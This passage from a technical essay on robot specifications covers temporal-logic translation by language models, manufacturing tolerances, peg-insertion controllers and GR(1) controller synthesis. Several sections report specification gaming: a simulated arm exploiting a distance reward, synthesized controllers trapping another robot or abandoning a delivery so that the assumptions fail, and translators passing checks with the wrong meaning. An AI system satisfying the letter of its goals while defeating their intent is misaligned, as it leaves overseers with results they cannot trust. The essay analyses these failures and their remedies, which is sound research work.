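which is equivalent to "the sensor never reports a person". If this also holds in every possible run of the cell, the arm's stopping had nothing to do with the original result, and the engineer should look at the sensor. If it holds in just one recorded run, the explanation may be a quiet shift with no visitors.

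Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, describe an earlier tool by Dokhanchi and colleagues that checks for vacuity, for formulas that are true whatever happens, and for redundant requirements. Their own tool looks for requirements that contradict each other. In one of their examples, from a railroad system, two requirements concern an angle:

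- At every time step from 3 to 50, the angle must reach at least 80 at some point between 5 and 20 steps later.
- If the angle is at least 80 at any step from 10 to 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps after that.

Each requirement looks reasonable alone, but no signal can satisfy both. The first requirement, applied at step 5, forces the angle to reach 80 somewhere between steps 10 and 25. Suppose it does so at step 20. The second requirement then keeps the angle below 60 from step 40 to step 60, while the first, applied at step 35, requires it to reach 80 between steps 40 and 55. The same conflict follows if the angle reaches 80 at any other step between 10 and 25.

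Checks like these catch formulas that permit everything or nothing, but do not show whether a formula matches its author's intention. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator to turn English requirements into temporal logic, rewarding it when its formulas passed automatic checks. Of its outputs, 86% could be satisfied and were not trivially true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. At least 58% therefore passed the checks with the wrong meaning. The translator is based on an older language model, and current models are much more accurate.

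### Translating instructions with language models

In November 2026, Schön, Banse and colleagues tested two recent models and their own small translator, which can run on a robot (*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, 2026). They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Type of instruction | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small onboard translator |
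|---|---|---|---|
| Visit places and handle objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Sentences with formula structures not seen in training | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Even in the best result, about 17 of the 599 rover commands have wrong formulas. Some mistakes could be serious, since the rover's tasks include fetching an explosive charge, blasting a vein and leaving the blast zone within 60 seconds. A language model paraphrased the commands, and human operators may word theirs less clearly.

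The sentences in the middle row come from a dataset by Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They found translation succeeds less often as the required formula grows larger and its time operators more deeply nested. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right when the prompt included examples.

Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguity in the instructions. *LTLGuard* (2026) points out that one widely used evaluation accepts only the meaning an expert had in mind, even if the English has another plausible reading. A better model cannot remove these errors without asking the user what they meant. Schön and colleagues designed their translator not to ask, because a robot may have to act on an instruction immediately. The translator always produces a well-formed formula, but the formula may have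 the wrong meaning.

In these experiments, software checks each translation against a reference formula. A working robot has no reference formula, so someone else must check the translation. Melani and colleagues say that translation by language models requires accurate human supervision. However, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) finds that virtually none of the tools it cites for generating formal statements involve people meaningfully, and that the tools often use AI to check the output. If supervising means reading the formula, the experiments by Siu, Hurley and their colleagues suggest that the supervisor will approve many bad formulas.

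### Examples in place of formulas

People might judge a robot's behavior better than they judge a formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software find runs that only just satisfy a specification, since these are likely to include situations that the specification's writers did not consider. Under the peg cell's 10-newton rule, the software might show the engineer a run that peaks at 9.9 newtons, and the engineer could decide whether that is acceptable. Hurley and colleagues have not tested the idea.

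Prasad and colleagues built and tested a related tool, PICK. The user describes a rule in English, and a language model proposes several formulas. The tool then finds examples that some of the formulas accept and others reject. For the two red-light formulas above, one such example is "on, off, on, then off forever." The user accepts or rejects each example, and the tool discards a formula after two judgments against it. If the tool discards every formula, the user learns that either the candidates or the description needs revision.

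In their temporal logic study, 50 crowdworkers with no assumed knowledge of the logic used PICK on three tasks. They reached the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. The comparison favors PICK somewhat, because the trained people had to write their formulas, while the crowdworkers always had a correct one among the candidates. The advantage was statistically significant for only one task, which involved a light that comes on exactly once.

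The tool's other studies had proper control groups, but they concerned access rules and text patterns rather than robots. On a set of access rules for accounting documents, 40% of people who read the candidate policies chose the right one, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. In a date-format task where none of the candidates was correct, 26% of the readers noticed, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. On some other tasks, the gains from judging examples were small or not significant.

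Another remedy is to use specification patterns, which are ready-made formulas for common requirements, such as visiting places in order or avoiding a place. The engineer only fills in the names. Schön and colleagues' onboard translator picks patterns from a catalog instead of composing a formula symbol by symbol. On the rover commands, it made errors 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the best small language model trained on the same data. The translator's underlying model also differed, so patterns may not account for the whole gain. The experiment did not test whether patterns help people.

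*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that builds the formula from a person's answers to plain-language questions and judgments of example runs. A study with human users has yet to be done.

Examples can show only what the software represents. If every candidate formula for the peg cell concerns depth, force and the gripper, the examples will differ only in those, and none will show the measuring gauge falling off the bench. A simulation of the whole cell could show the fall, but only if somebody had thought to include the gauge.

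## Parts within tolerance that still do not fit or work

Engineering drawings permit a range of results on purpose, unlike a temporal formula, which may permit behavior its author never noticed. No machine can cut every peg to exactly 19.95 mm, and no instrument could confirm that size, so no peg would pass if the drawing required it. The peg cell's drawings allow pegs from 19.93 to 19.97 mm across and holes from 20.03 to 20.07 mm. Under ISO's convention for reading drawings, every size within the range counts as equally correct.

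Contrary to that convention, some parts within tolerance do not fit together, and others fit but work badly. Both cases are evidence against the coverage premise, and they occur even in factories with an exact drawing for every part.

### What a diameter leaves open

The tightest acceptable pairing of peg and hole has a clearance, or difference in diameter, of 20.03 − 19.97 = 0.06 mm. If a 19.97 mm peg is bowed by 0.07 mm along the part that enters the hole, a caliper still reads 19.97 mm everywhere because it measures between opposite points. But the narrowest cylinder that could contain that part of the peg is 19.97 + 0.07 = 20.04 mm across, so the peg jams in a 20.03 mm hole.

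Under ISO's 2012 standard, a complete drawing has to specify which of the two measurements applies. An engineer who specified the caliper measurement would satisfy that rule, but the bent peg would still pass inspection. To rule out the bent peg, the engineer has to require that the whole peg fit inside a perfect 19.97 mm cylinder.

Even a fully defined measurement may be a poor test of whether a part does its job. Suppose the peg is the pivot of a lever 200 mm long. In the tightest pair, the peg can tilt by 0.06 mm over its 30 mm of depth, which moves the lever's tip by 0.06 ÷ 30 × 200 = 0.4 mm. In the loosest acceptable pair, the clearance is 0.14 mm and the tip moves by about 0.9 mm. If the mechanism fails when the tip moves more than 0.5 mm, it works with the tightest pair but fails with the loosest, although all four parts passed inspection.

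### Four spacers in a slot

Small deviations in several parts can also add up. For example, a later station might slide four spacers, each 10 mm thick with a tolerance of ±0.1 mm, into a slot. Engineers call the accumulated deviation a stack-up and usually calculate it in one of two ways.

The worst-case method assumes only that every spacer is within its tolerance, and it adds the four tolerances to get 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 mm. The slot then has to be 40.4 mm wide, which leaves a 0.8 mm gap if all four spacers are as thin as the tolerance allows.

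The other method takes the root of the sum of the squares:

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2+0.1^2+0.1^2}=0.2\ \text{mm}$$

This assumes that the spacers' deviations are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of a third of the tolerance. Thick and thin spacers then mostly cancel out, and 99.7% of stacks come within 0.2 mm of 40 mm, so the designer can make the slot 40.2 mm wide. The worst-case method would allow that slot only if each spacer were accurate to within 0.05 mm, and such spacers usually cost more to make.

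The saving depends on how the spacers vary inside their tolerance. Here are three machines that might cut them:

| Thickness of the spacers | Spacers out of tolerance | Stacks too tall for a 40.2 mm slot |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centered on 10 mm, standard deviation 0.033 mm | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| Spread evenly from 9.9 to 10.1 mm | None | 4.2% |
| Bell curve centered on 10.05 mm, standard deviation 0.017 mm | 0.13% | 50% |

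Stacks from the machine with no rejects jam 30 times as often as stacks from the first machine. The third machine is the most consistent, but its errors all go in the same direction, so they add up and half its stacks jam.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the root-sum-of-squares method adds a domain assumption about the whole population of spacers. Nobody can check this assumption by inspecting one spacer, and a robot that receives four acceptable spacers totaling 40.25 mm cannot make them fit. The worst-case method needs no such assumption. If the drawings fully define the shapes, the fit follows logically from the tolerances. A factory can therefore have a complete specification for fit if it pays for closer tolerances or accepts looser assemblies.

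### Losses inside the limits

Whether the product works well is harder to guarantee. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi objected to treating everything inside the limits alike. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, illustrate the objection with a resistor specified at 5 ohms, give or take 0.10. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 ohms fails, though there is hardly any difference in quality between them. Taguchi instead gave every part a loss that grows with the square of its distance from the target m:

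$$L(y)=k\,(y-m)^2$$

If a resistor exactly at the limit causes a loss of 30 cents, k is 0.30 ÷ 0.10² = 30 dollars per square ohm. The resistor that passes then causes a loss of 29.4 cents and the one that fails causes a loss of 30.6 cents, while a resistor of exactly 5 ohms causes no loss.

The average loss for a whole production line depends on its mean μ and its standard deviation σ:

$$k\left[\sigma^2+(\mu-m)^2\right]$$

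The bracketed term is the mean squared deviation from the target. For output spread evenly across a tolerance of ±T, it is T²/3. For a centered bell curve with a standard deviation of T/3, it is T²/9, a third as much. In the resistor example, the even spread costs 10 cents per resistor and the bell curve 3.3 cents. The even spread produces no rejects and the bell curve about 0.27%, but the even spread would be cheaper only if each reject cost more than about $25.

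In *Robust Quality* (1990), Taguchi and Clausing used evidence from real factories. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, recounts their comparison of vehicle transmissions made in the United States and Japan from the same plans. The Japanese transmissions had much lower costs for production, scrap, rework and warranty claims. The difference was larger for televisions that Sony built in both countries. In both cases, the American team tried to get each unit within specification. These results fit Taguchi's theory but are weak evidence for it, because factories in two countries can differ in many ways besides how closely they aim for the target.

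The loss formula is only a model of what customers care about. Maghsoodloo and colleagues use a version of it to compare two cable suppliers whose samples all meet the minimum strength. They calculate an average loss of $3,855 per cable for one supplier and $2,701 for the other. These figures depend on the assumptions that a cable exactly at the minimum causes a loss of $5,000 and that the loss is inversely proportional to the square of the strength.

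For the spacers, the formula even ranks the machines in the wrong order. The evenly spread output scores worst, with a mean squared deviation of 0.0033, compared with 0.0028 for the machine that cuts 0.05 mm too thick. Yet the thick spacers jam 12 times as often, because the formula is applied to one spacer at a time and leaves out how errors add up across four. Taguchi still had a reason to prefer the consistent machine. A consistent error is much easier to trace and correct, as Cannella (2001) explains in a summary of *Robust Quality*. Setting that machine to cut 0.05 mm thinner would make it the best of the three.

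### The robot as one more link in the stack

A robot adds its own deviations to those of the parts. *LABIT* (Schempp, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that accounts for both. The robot assembles a simplified electric drive, modeled on those in e-bikes, from standard screws, pins, plugs and hoses and from 3D-printed housings and gears. Assembly takes 59 steps, including 25 grasps, 24 insertions and five screwing operations.

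Each step scores up to nine points for difficulty, including up to three for a tight fit. To set the thresholds for fit, Schempp and colleagues take three standard tolerance classes for parts (±0.2, ±0.5 and ±1 mm) and add 0.03 mm to each for the robot's repeatability, which is how closely the arm returns to the same position. They double the sums because errors can go in either direction, which gives 0.46, 1.06 and 2.06 mm. A fit with less than 1.1 mm of clearance gets three points, and one with 2.1 mm or more gets one.

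The peg cell easily scores three points for its nominal clearance of 0.1 mm. Its tightest pair leaves 0.03 mm on each side of the peg, so an arm with a repeatability of 0.03 mm could use up the whole gap even if the fixture and gripper added no error. Shape adds one point, because a round peg can enter at any rotation. Material adds two, because steel and aluminum are both stiff, so a small misalignment produces a large force and can jam the peg.

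Schempp and colleagues ran the assembly five times with a conventional controller. It followed hand-written motions, regulated the contact force and used no camera to correct its aim.

| Steps | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Grasping, average | 100% |
| Insertion, average | 82.3% |
| Screwing, average | 80% |
| Inserting the outside plug | 40% |
| Turning over and attaching the middle housing | 20% |
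| Turning over and aligning the housing module | 0% |

Grasping went well because a feeder presented every part in the same position. The main problem was that the housings slipped in the gripper as the arm turned them over, and small fits left little room for the resulting error. Schempp and colleagues deliberately kept the controller simple and regard its results as a lower bound. Most of these failures are execution errors that a more detailed drawing would not have prevented.

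### Fifty-nine steps in a row

After each failure, a person put the assembly right so that the robot could attempt the next step. Without that help, the robot finishes the product only if every step succeeds. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is the product of their reliabilities:

$$R=R_1\times R_2\times\cdots\times R_{59}$$

If any step has 0% reliability, R is zero. A robot that performs each of the 59 steps with 99% reliability finishes only about 55% of its assemblies, because 0.99^59 ≈ 0.55. To finish 90% of them, it needs 99.82% reliability at each step.

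The formula can underestimate how many assemblies succeed. If one badly seated housing spoils three later steps, those failures all occur in one assembly instead of ruining several. Five runs are also too few to measure reliabilities this high. All 125 grasps succeeded, but a robot with a true reliability of 97.6% would do the same about one time in 20. That robot would complete 25 grasps in a row only a little over half the time.

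### Insertion with hundredths of a millimeter to spare

Learned controllers now handle much tighter fits than the conventional one did. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained controllers entirely in simulation and used them on a real arm without further training. A person first guides the arm to the hole to record the hole's position. During insertion, the controller receives this position, the arm's motion and the force on the fingertips.

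At a nominal clearance of 0.02 mm, the system succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with round pegs, 20 of 20 with hexagonal pegs, 17 of 20 with triangular pegs and 18 of 20 with L-shaped pegs. Controllers trained without the force signal succeeded in 45 of the 80 trials. The system also completed all 20 tasks on a public benchmark whose pegs and boards NIST has manufactured to uniform specifications. This was the first perfect score under the benchmark's rules.

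Force feedback matters because the recorded position of the hole is never exact, and the controller can use the forces measured when the peg touches the rim to correct its course. In another test with the hexagonal peg, Ma and colleagues gave the controller a hole position that was wrong by 2 to 3 mm, at least 100 times the clearance. The controller succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with force feedback and 7 of 15 without it.

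Three other projects from 2026 gave their robots different information:

- Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reach to Insert*, had the robot find and pick up the peg before inserting it. The controller steered by camera images and used touch only during training, to judge which actions were good.
- Lian, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances*, inserted a shaft 169.90 mm across into a 170.00 mm hole, guided by a pair of cameras.
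- Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Precise Assembly*, provided neither a camera nor a force sensor nor the hole's position. The controller had only its own actions and the motion of its joints, which contact disturbs slightly.

| Study | Clearance | Successful insertions by real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.02 mm | 75 of 80 |
| Meng and colleagues | 0.05 mm | 50 of 75 |
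| Lian and colleagues | 0.1 mm | 20 of 20 |
| Meng and colleagues | 0.25 mm | 71 of 75 |
| Meng and colleagues | 1.5 mm | 73 of 75 |
| Bronars and colleagues | 1 to 3 mm | 173 of 237 |

In the work by Meng and colleagues, where only the clearance changes, tighter fits fail more often. Across studies, the information the robot has matters at least as much as clearance. The blind robot had the loosest fits in the table but failed more than a quarter of the time, even though its controller was nearly perfect in simulation.

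The robot must also stay within force limits. At 0.05 mm, the contact force in the trials by Meng and colleagues varied by up to 20 newtons, twice the peg cell's limit. An earlier version of their controller, trained without touch, exceeded 50 newtons. Ma and colleagues measured an average peak force of 2.65 newtons with the misreported hole positions.

Lian and colleagues measured how success depends on sensing by adding random noise, in simulation, to the positions the controller received. They compared the size of the noise with the 0.1 mm gap.

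| Noise level | Success late in training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.02 | 97.4% |
| 0.05 | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 62.0% |
| 0.2 | 32.8% |

Noise as large as the gap reduced the controller's successful insertions by more than a third. Such noise is realistic, because the stated accuracy of the real cameras is 0.012 mm plus 0.012 mm for each meter of distance. At 10 meters, the far end of their range, the error can reach 0.13 mm.

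The change from simulation to real sensors hurt conventional methods most. One method, which measured the parts' positions with cameras and then moved the shaft into place, succeeded in every simulated trial and 75% of the real ones. The success rate of a spiral search for the hole fell from 97% to 60%. The learned controller succeeded in all 20 real trials, after extra practice on the real robot. The shaft and hole dimensions were equally exact in both settings, so the conventional methods' losses came from errors in the robot's estimates of where the parts were.

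These rates are still low for a long assembly. A single controller from *InsertAnything* succeeded in 152 of 160 trials (95%) with eight kinds of real part that it had never practiced with, including USB plugs and battery connectors. At that rate, a robot would complete 24 insertions in a row 29% of the time. If it could retry each failed insertion once with the same chance of success, the figure would rise to 94%, but this requires a completion test that reliably detects failures.

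### Whether a robot would aim for the edge of a tolerance

All these robots aim for the target and sometimes miss, but a robot might instead learn to aim for the edge of the tolerance. The corrected completion test in the peg cell accepts any depth from 29.5 to 30.5 mm, so if the factory also rewards speed, the arm earns more by letting go at 29.5 mm. Every peg would then pass the test but stand 0.5 mm too high. If the designer calculated the fit of the cover by root sum of squares, which assumes that high and low pegs cancel out, the cover might not fit.

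Taguchi similarly complained, in Cannella's summary, that managers who work to fixed limits settle for being within the acceptable range and may set wider tolerances than the product needs. A learning program that receives the same reward anywhere inside the limits has the same incentive to settle.

None of the five robot studies reports a robot that steers toward a tolerance limit. In the nearest case, a simulated arm exploited a distance formula and gained nothing from any tolerance. Ma and colleagues first tried a commonly used reward based on the distance between the peg and its final position. When the arm failed to get the peg into a tight hole, it set the peg down beside the block that contained the hole. With the peg cell's dimensions, a peg resting on the rim is 30 mm from its final position. If the housing's wall is 5 mm thick, a peg standing next to the housing at the correct height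 is only 25 mm away, so it gets a higher reward.

Ma and colleagues replaced the formula with separate rewards for sideways alignment, rotation and depth. They scaled down the depth reward as the peg moves sideways, so that only 8% of it remains at 25 mm. Training directly for full insertion almost never succeeded with the old formula, but with the new rewards the arm succeeded in 98.2% of simulated hexagonal insertions by the end of training.

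The new reward also keeps rising as the peg approaches the center of the hole, so the arm gains by improving a result that is already acceptable. An engineer could do the same for the peg's depth by subtracting Taguchi's loss from the reward. The arm would then aim for 30 mm instead of stopping at 29.5 mm. But it would also keep gaining from small improvements even when they worsened something the reward omits. A pass-or-fail test avoids this problem.

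## Controllers that satisfy a specification by blocking its assumptions

Learned controllers insert most pegs, but nobody has proved that they will succeed on any given attempt. Controller synthesis provides a proof that the controller meets its specification for every behavior of the surroundings that the environment assumptions allow. This makes the controller premise true by construction. However, some synthesized controllers satisfy their specification by preventing the assumptions from coming true, and they never finish the task.

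### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis programs treat the specification as a two-player game between the robot and the environment, which stands for everything the robot does not control. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes this setup as the common one. In each round, the environment chooses an event, such as a housing arriving or a grasp slipping, and the robot chooses a response. If the robot has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, the specification is "realizable", and the program turns the strategy into a controller with a finite number of states.

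Treating the environment as an opponent makes the result strong, because a controller that can beat an opponent can also cope with bad luck. It also makes assumptions necessary. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) gives the example of a robot that must patrol two rooms joined by a door. An opponent controlling the door would keep it shut forever, so no winning strategy exists unless the specification assumes that the door keeps opening.

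With full linear temporal logic, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Roboticists therefore often use a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", for which the growth is only singly exponential. For a size of 5, that is roughly the difference between 2⁵ = 32 and 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The restricted form still covers most of the well-known specification patterns, according to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a language for writing such specifications. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include conditions on the start, on every step, and on what must happen again and again. If a belt brought housings to the peg cell, its specification might contain these:

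| When the condition applies | Environment assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The fixture is empty | The arm is in its rest position |
| At every step | The belt does not advance while the arm is over it | The contact force is at most 10 newtons |
| Again and again, without end | A new housing arrives | The arm seats a peg |

An implication connects the two sides: if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold. For the last row, with □◇ for "again and again, without end", it is

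$$\Box\Diamond\,(\text{housing arrives}) \;\rightarrow\; \Box\Diamond\,(\text{peg seated})$$

This is false in only one case:

| Do housings keep arriving? | Does the arm keep seating pegs? | Is the implication true? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

The bottom row is reasonable if the belt breaks down, since the arm is not at fault for seating no pegs when there are no housings. But the formula does not depend on why the housings stopped. Because the belt cannot advance while the arm is over it, a controller that parks the arm there stops the deliveries and satisfies the formula without seating any pegs. The formula is satisfied vacuously, as with the unplugged safety sensor, but here the robot itself made the assumption false.

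Ehlers and colleagues describe how the robot could exploit the door in the same way. If the specification also assumes that the door never opens while the robot stands just inside it, the robot can stand there forever and never patrol. An engineer could rewrite the assumption to let the door stay closed in that case, but they point out that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, so adding an exception for each would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

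*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) explains that under GR(1), a robot may break an "every step" guarantee only after an assumption has already failed. Suppose a specification assumes that the belt advances at least once in every two steps, which it can do only while a gate is open, and requires that the robot never keep the gate closed for two steps in a row. Under ordinary logic, the robot could satisfy the specification by closing the gate for two steps and forcing the belt to break the assumption. Under GR(1)'s stricter reading, the robot fails because it broke its own rule first. Similarly, the arm parked over the belt still has to obey the 10-newton limit, but it doesn't have to do its job.

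### Two robots in a maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Our robot's goal | Empty | Other robot's goal |
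| Lower row | Other robot's goal and starting cell | Empty | Our robot's goal and starting cell |

The synthesis program controls "our" robot, and the other robot belongs to the environment. The other robot moves first in each round. Each robot can move at most one cell and cannot enter an occupied one. Our robot must keep visiting both its goals. The specification assumes that the other robot will keep visiting both of its own goals. Without this assumption, the other robot could stay in the middle column forever and make our robot's task impossible.

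In the intended solution, the robots take turns. Our robot waits in the lower right until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then advances to the lower middle cell. When the other robot reaches the upper right, our robot goes up and left to its second goal. The two return in the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the specification to slugs, a program for GR(1) synthesis, which produced a different strategy. If the other robot sets off at once, the game can go like this:

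1. The other robot moves right, to the lower middle cell. Our robot stays in the lower right.
2. The other robot moves up. Our robot moves left, to the lower middle cell.
3. The other robot moves right and reaches its goal in the upper right. Our robot moves left again, to the lower left.
4. Our robot stays in the lower left forever.

The other robot can never return to its goal in the lower left, so the assumption about it is false. That makes the implication true, and our robot satisfies the specification even though it never visits the upper left or goes back to the lower right.

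If the other robot instead pauses in its starting cell, our robot moves to the lower middle and stays there. The other robot then has a wall above it and our robot beside it, so it can never leave.

Ehlers and colleagues explain why the standard algorithm finds such strategies. It works backward from the robot's goal, starting with positions from which the robot can reach the goal in one move whatever the environment does. It also accepts "waiting zones", where the robot may stay as long as the environment has not met one of its own goals. These include positions where the robot waits for a door to open and positions where it holds the door shut, because the algorithm does not check whether the environment could still meet its goal. The algorithm also counts positions that leave the environment with no legal move as immediate wins, and may find them before a route to the goal.

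In another of their examples, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, possibly a person. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away after the two have been side by side for a long time. When the obstacle is in a corner, the synthesized controller sends the robot to its goal only if the robot is already very close to it. Otherwise, the robot traps the obstacle in the corner.

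Majumdar and colleagues tested the standard algorithm on mazes of five sizes, and its controllers blocked the other robot in all of them. They then let the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled robot. This made blocking impossible, so the algorithm had to produce controllers that do the task.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Controller states when blocking is possible | Controller states when blocking is impossible |
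|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 35 |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,119 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 3,926 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 744 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 4,938 |

The blocking controllers are small because our robot only has to reach one cell and stay there. A designer who chose the smallest controller, or the one that took the least time to compute, would therefore end up with a useless one.

### A delivery robot that stops trying

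Researchers built the maze to illustrate the problem, but Conner and colleagues ran into the same problem while developing software that generates controllers for practical tasks. In one task, a simulated robot has to fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on a dining table. The controller chooses actions such as moving, grabbing and placing, and the environment determines whether each one succeeds. After a failed move, the robot has to log the failure before it tries again.

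An opponent who made every move fail would always win, so Conner and colleagues tried assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed. One version of this assumption, with ○ for "at the next moment", was

$$\Box\Diamond\,(\text{moving} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{arrived})$$

The assumption requires the part in parentheses to be true at infinitely many moments. But that part is true whenever the robot is not moving, including every time it logs a failure. The environment can therefore make every move fail and still satisfy the assumption, so the synthesis program correctly reported that no winning strategy existed.

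A natural repair is to give the specification a memory:

$$\Box\Diamond\,(\text{pending} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{arrived})$$

Here "pending" becomes true when the robot starts a move and stays true until a move succeeds. The table compares the parts in parentheses during a series of failed moves.

| Moment | Robot's action | True without memory? | True with memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves and fails | No | No |
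| 2 | Logs the failure | Yes | No |
| 3 | Moves and fails | No | No |
| 4 | Logs the failure | Yes | No |
| 5 onward | Does anything except move | Yes | No |

If the robot keeps trying and every move fails, the version with memory is never true, so the environment has broken the assumption. The designers wanted that result. But the assumption also fails in the bottom row, where the robot gives up after a failure. "Pending" stays true, and no move can succeed because the robot attempts none. The environment cannot satisfy the assumption whatever it does, so the specification no longer requires the robot to deliver.

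With the memory, the program found winning strategies, and they included this way out. In one, the robot can enter a loop of three states in which it repeatedly tries to put an item down and never moves again. Conner and colleagues generated 44 strategies by combining two ways of encoding the actions with 22 orderings of the variables, since both can change which winning strategy the program finds. All 44 contained a region from which the robot could no longer complete the delivery. A robot following one of these strategies might still deliver the food if it never entered that region.

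The same defect appeared in a version of the task with doors for the robot to open, and again in strategies for a quadcopter. The synthesis statistics did not reveal it. For the original delivery task, peak memory use was within 6% of that for sound specifications, and synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long. An automatic audit detected the defect before any of these strategies became a working controller.

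One might try to fix this by making it the robot's duty to retry. Conner and colleagues added such a guarantee for each action that could fail. For moving, it is

$$\Box\Diamond\,(\neg\text{pending} \lor \text{moving})$$

This new duty requires that, again and again, the robot either has no move pending or is attempting one. Adding it did not change the states and transitions the program produced, including the trap, because the duty is on the right-hand side of the implication, next to the duty to deliver, and a false assumption cancels both. An "every step" rule about when to retry or abandon the job would not be cancelled this way. Conner and colleagues mention such rules as an alternative but did not test them.

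The formulation that avoided the defect has no assumption about retries. It puts failure into the guarantee instead:

$$\Box\Diamond\,(\text{finished} \lor \text{an attempt fails})$$

The specification now has no assumption of eventual success for the robot to block, and the robot cannot invent failures because the environment decides each outcome. Without the pending memory, this was the only formulation that produced working controllers within the time limits for all six task versions with both encodings. Every controller that used this formulation passed the audit.

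However, the guarantee is weaker, because it ensures that the robot finishes only if the total number of failures is finite. If failures continued forever at a rate of one in ten attempts, a robot could satisfy the formula without ever finishing, even though most attempts succeeded.

### Specifications that permit blocking without causing it

A specification can have a loophole that the resulting controller does not use. Conner and colleagues used the same memory rule for a simulated coffee machine and for a puzzle in which a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers. Both specifications allowed a controller to win by breaking the assumption, but every strategy the researchers extracted passed the audit, across 40 random variable orders and both encodings.

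These results fit the observation by Skalse and colleagues that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The algorithm may favor whichever winning route it finds first, and in a small task that may be the intended one. Similarly, the robot on the grid goes to its goal instead of trapping the obstacle when the goal is close. An engineer who had tested the memory rule only on the coffee machine would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong to trust it on the delivery robot.

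In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications for loopholes that let a controller block the assumptions, and found that they were common. They did not count how many controllers actually do this. Majumdar and colleagues say that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that violate assumptions, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in factories.

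### Gaming with an exact goal and no learning

Majumdar and colleagues write that such controllers "satisfy the letter of the specification but not its intent". This is specification gaming, but several of its usual causes are missing. The robot that flipped the Lego brick learned from a reward that measured the wrong face of the brick. The maze example involves no training, reward or measurement error. Its goals are exact and its controller provably satisfies the specification, so these two properties are not enough to prevent gaming.

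These cases also show that two premises in the argument for complete specifications are connected. The surroundings premise is that the real surroundings satisfy the environment assumptions. An engineer cannot always confirm this before switching the robot on, because the robot's own behavior can make an assumption false. Some assumptions are untrue from the start, which is a separate problem, but the assumption in the maze would have been true if our robot had kept out of the way. The controller made the surroundings premise false while keeping the controller premise true.

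The maze's specification is incomplete if "complete" means including everything people value, since people also wanted the robots to share the maze and nobody wrote that down. But this omission is unlike the measuring gauge missing from the peg cell's files. The maze's specification already covers every cell, wall, robot and goal, so a longer inventory would not help. Adding a duty did not help the delivery robot either. Both specifications lack a restriction on how the robot may satisfy them.

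The delivery robot is the stronger evidence that this can happen by accident. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately built gaps into their tests of language models, whereas the memory rule looks like a sensible repair. Conner and colleagues wrote software to look for the defect only after an early strategy went wrong and somebody inspected it by hand.

### Ways to rule out blocking

Engineers can intervene before, during or after synthesis, and success at each stage establishes something different.

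| Remedy | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check the specification for well-separation | No controller can force the assumptions to be false | Whether the assumptions are true, and whether the guarantees describe what people want |
| Require non-conflicting synthesis | The environment can still satisfy its repeating assumptions at every moment | Whether it will, and whether facts missing from the model prevent it |
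| Audit the finished strategy | A path to the goal exists from every state the controller can reach | Whether every run follows such a path, and whether the robot blocks anyone on the way |

A specification is well-separated if the robot cannot force its assumptions to be false. To check this, software removes the robot's own rules and gives it an impossible goal:

$$\text{assumptions} \rightarrow \text{false}$$

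Because the robot can never reach this goal, it can win only by breaking the assumptions. If it has a winning strategy, the original specification has a loophole. Maoz and Ringert's tools also find a minimal set of assumptions that creates the loophole, so the engineer knows where to look.

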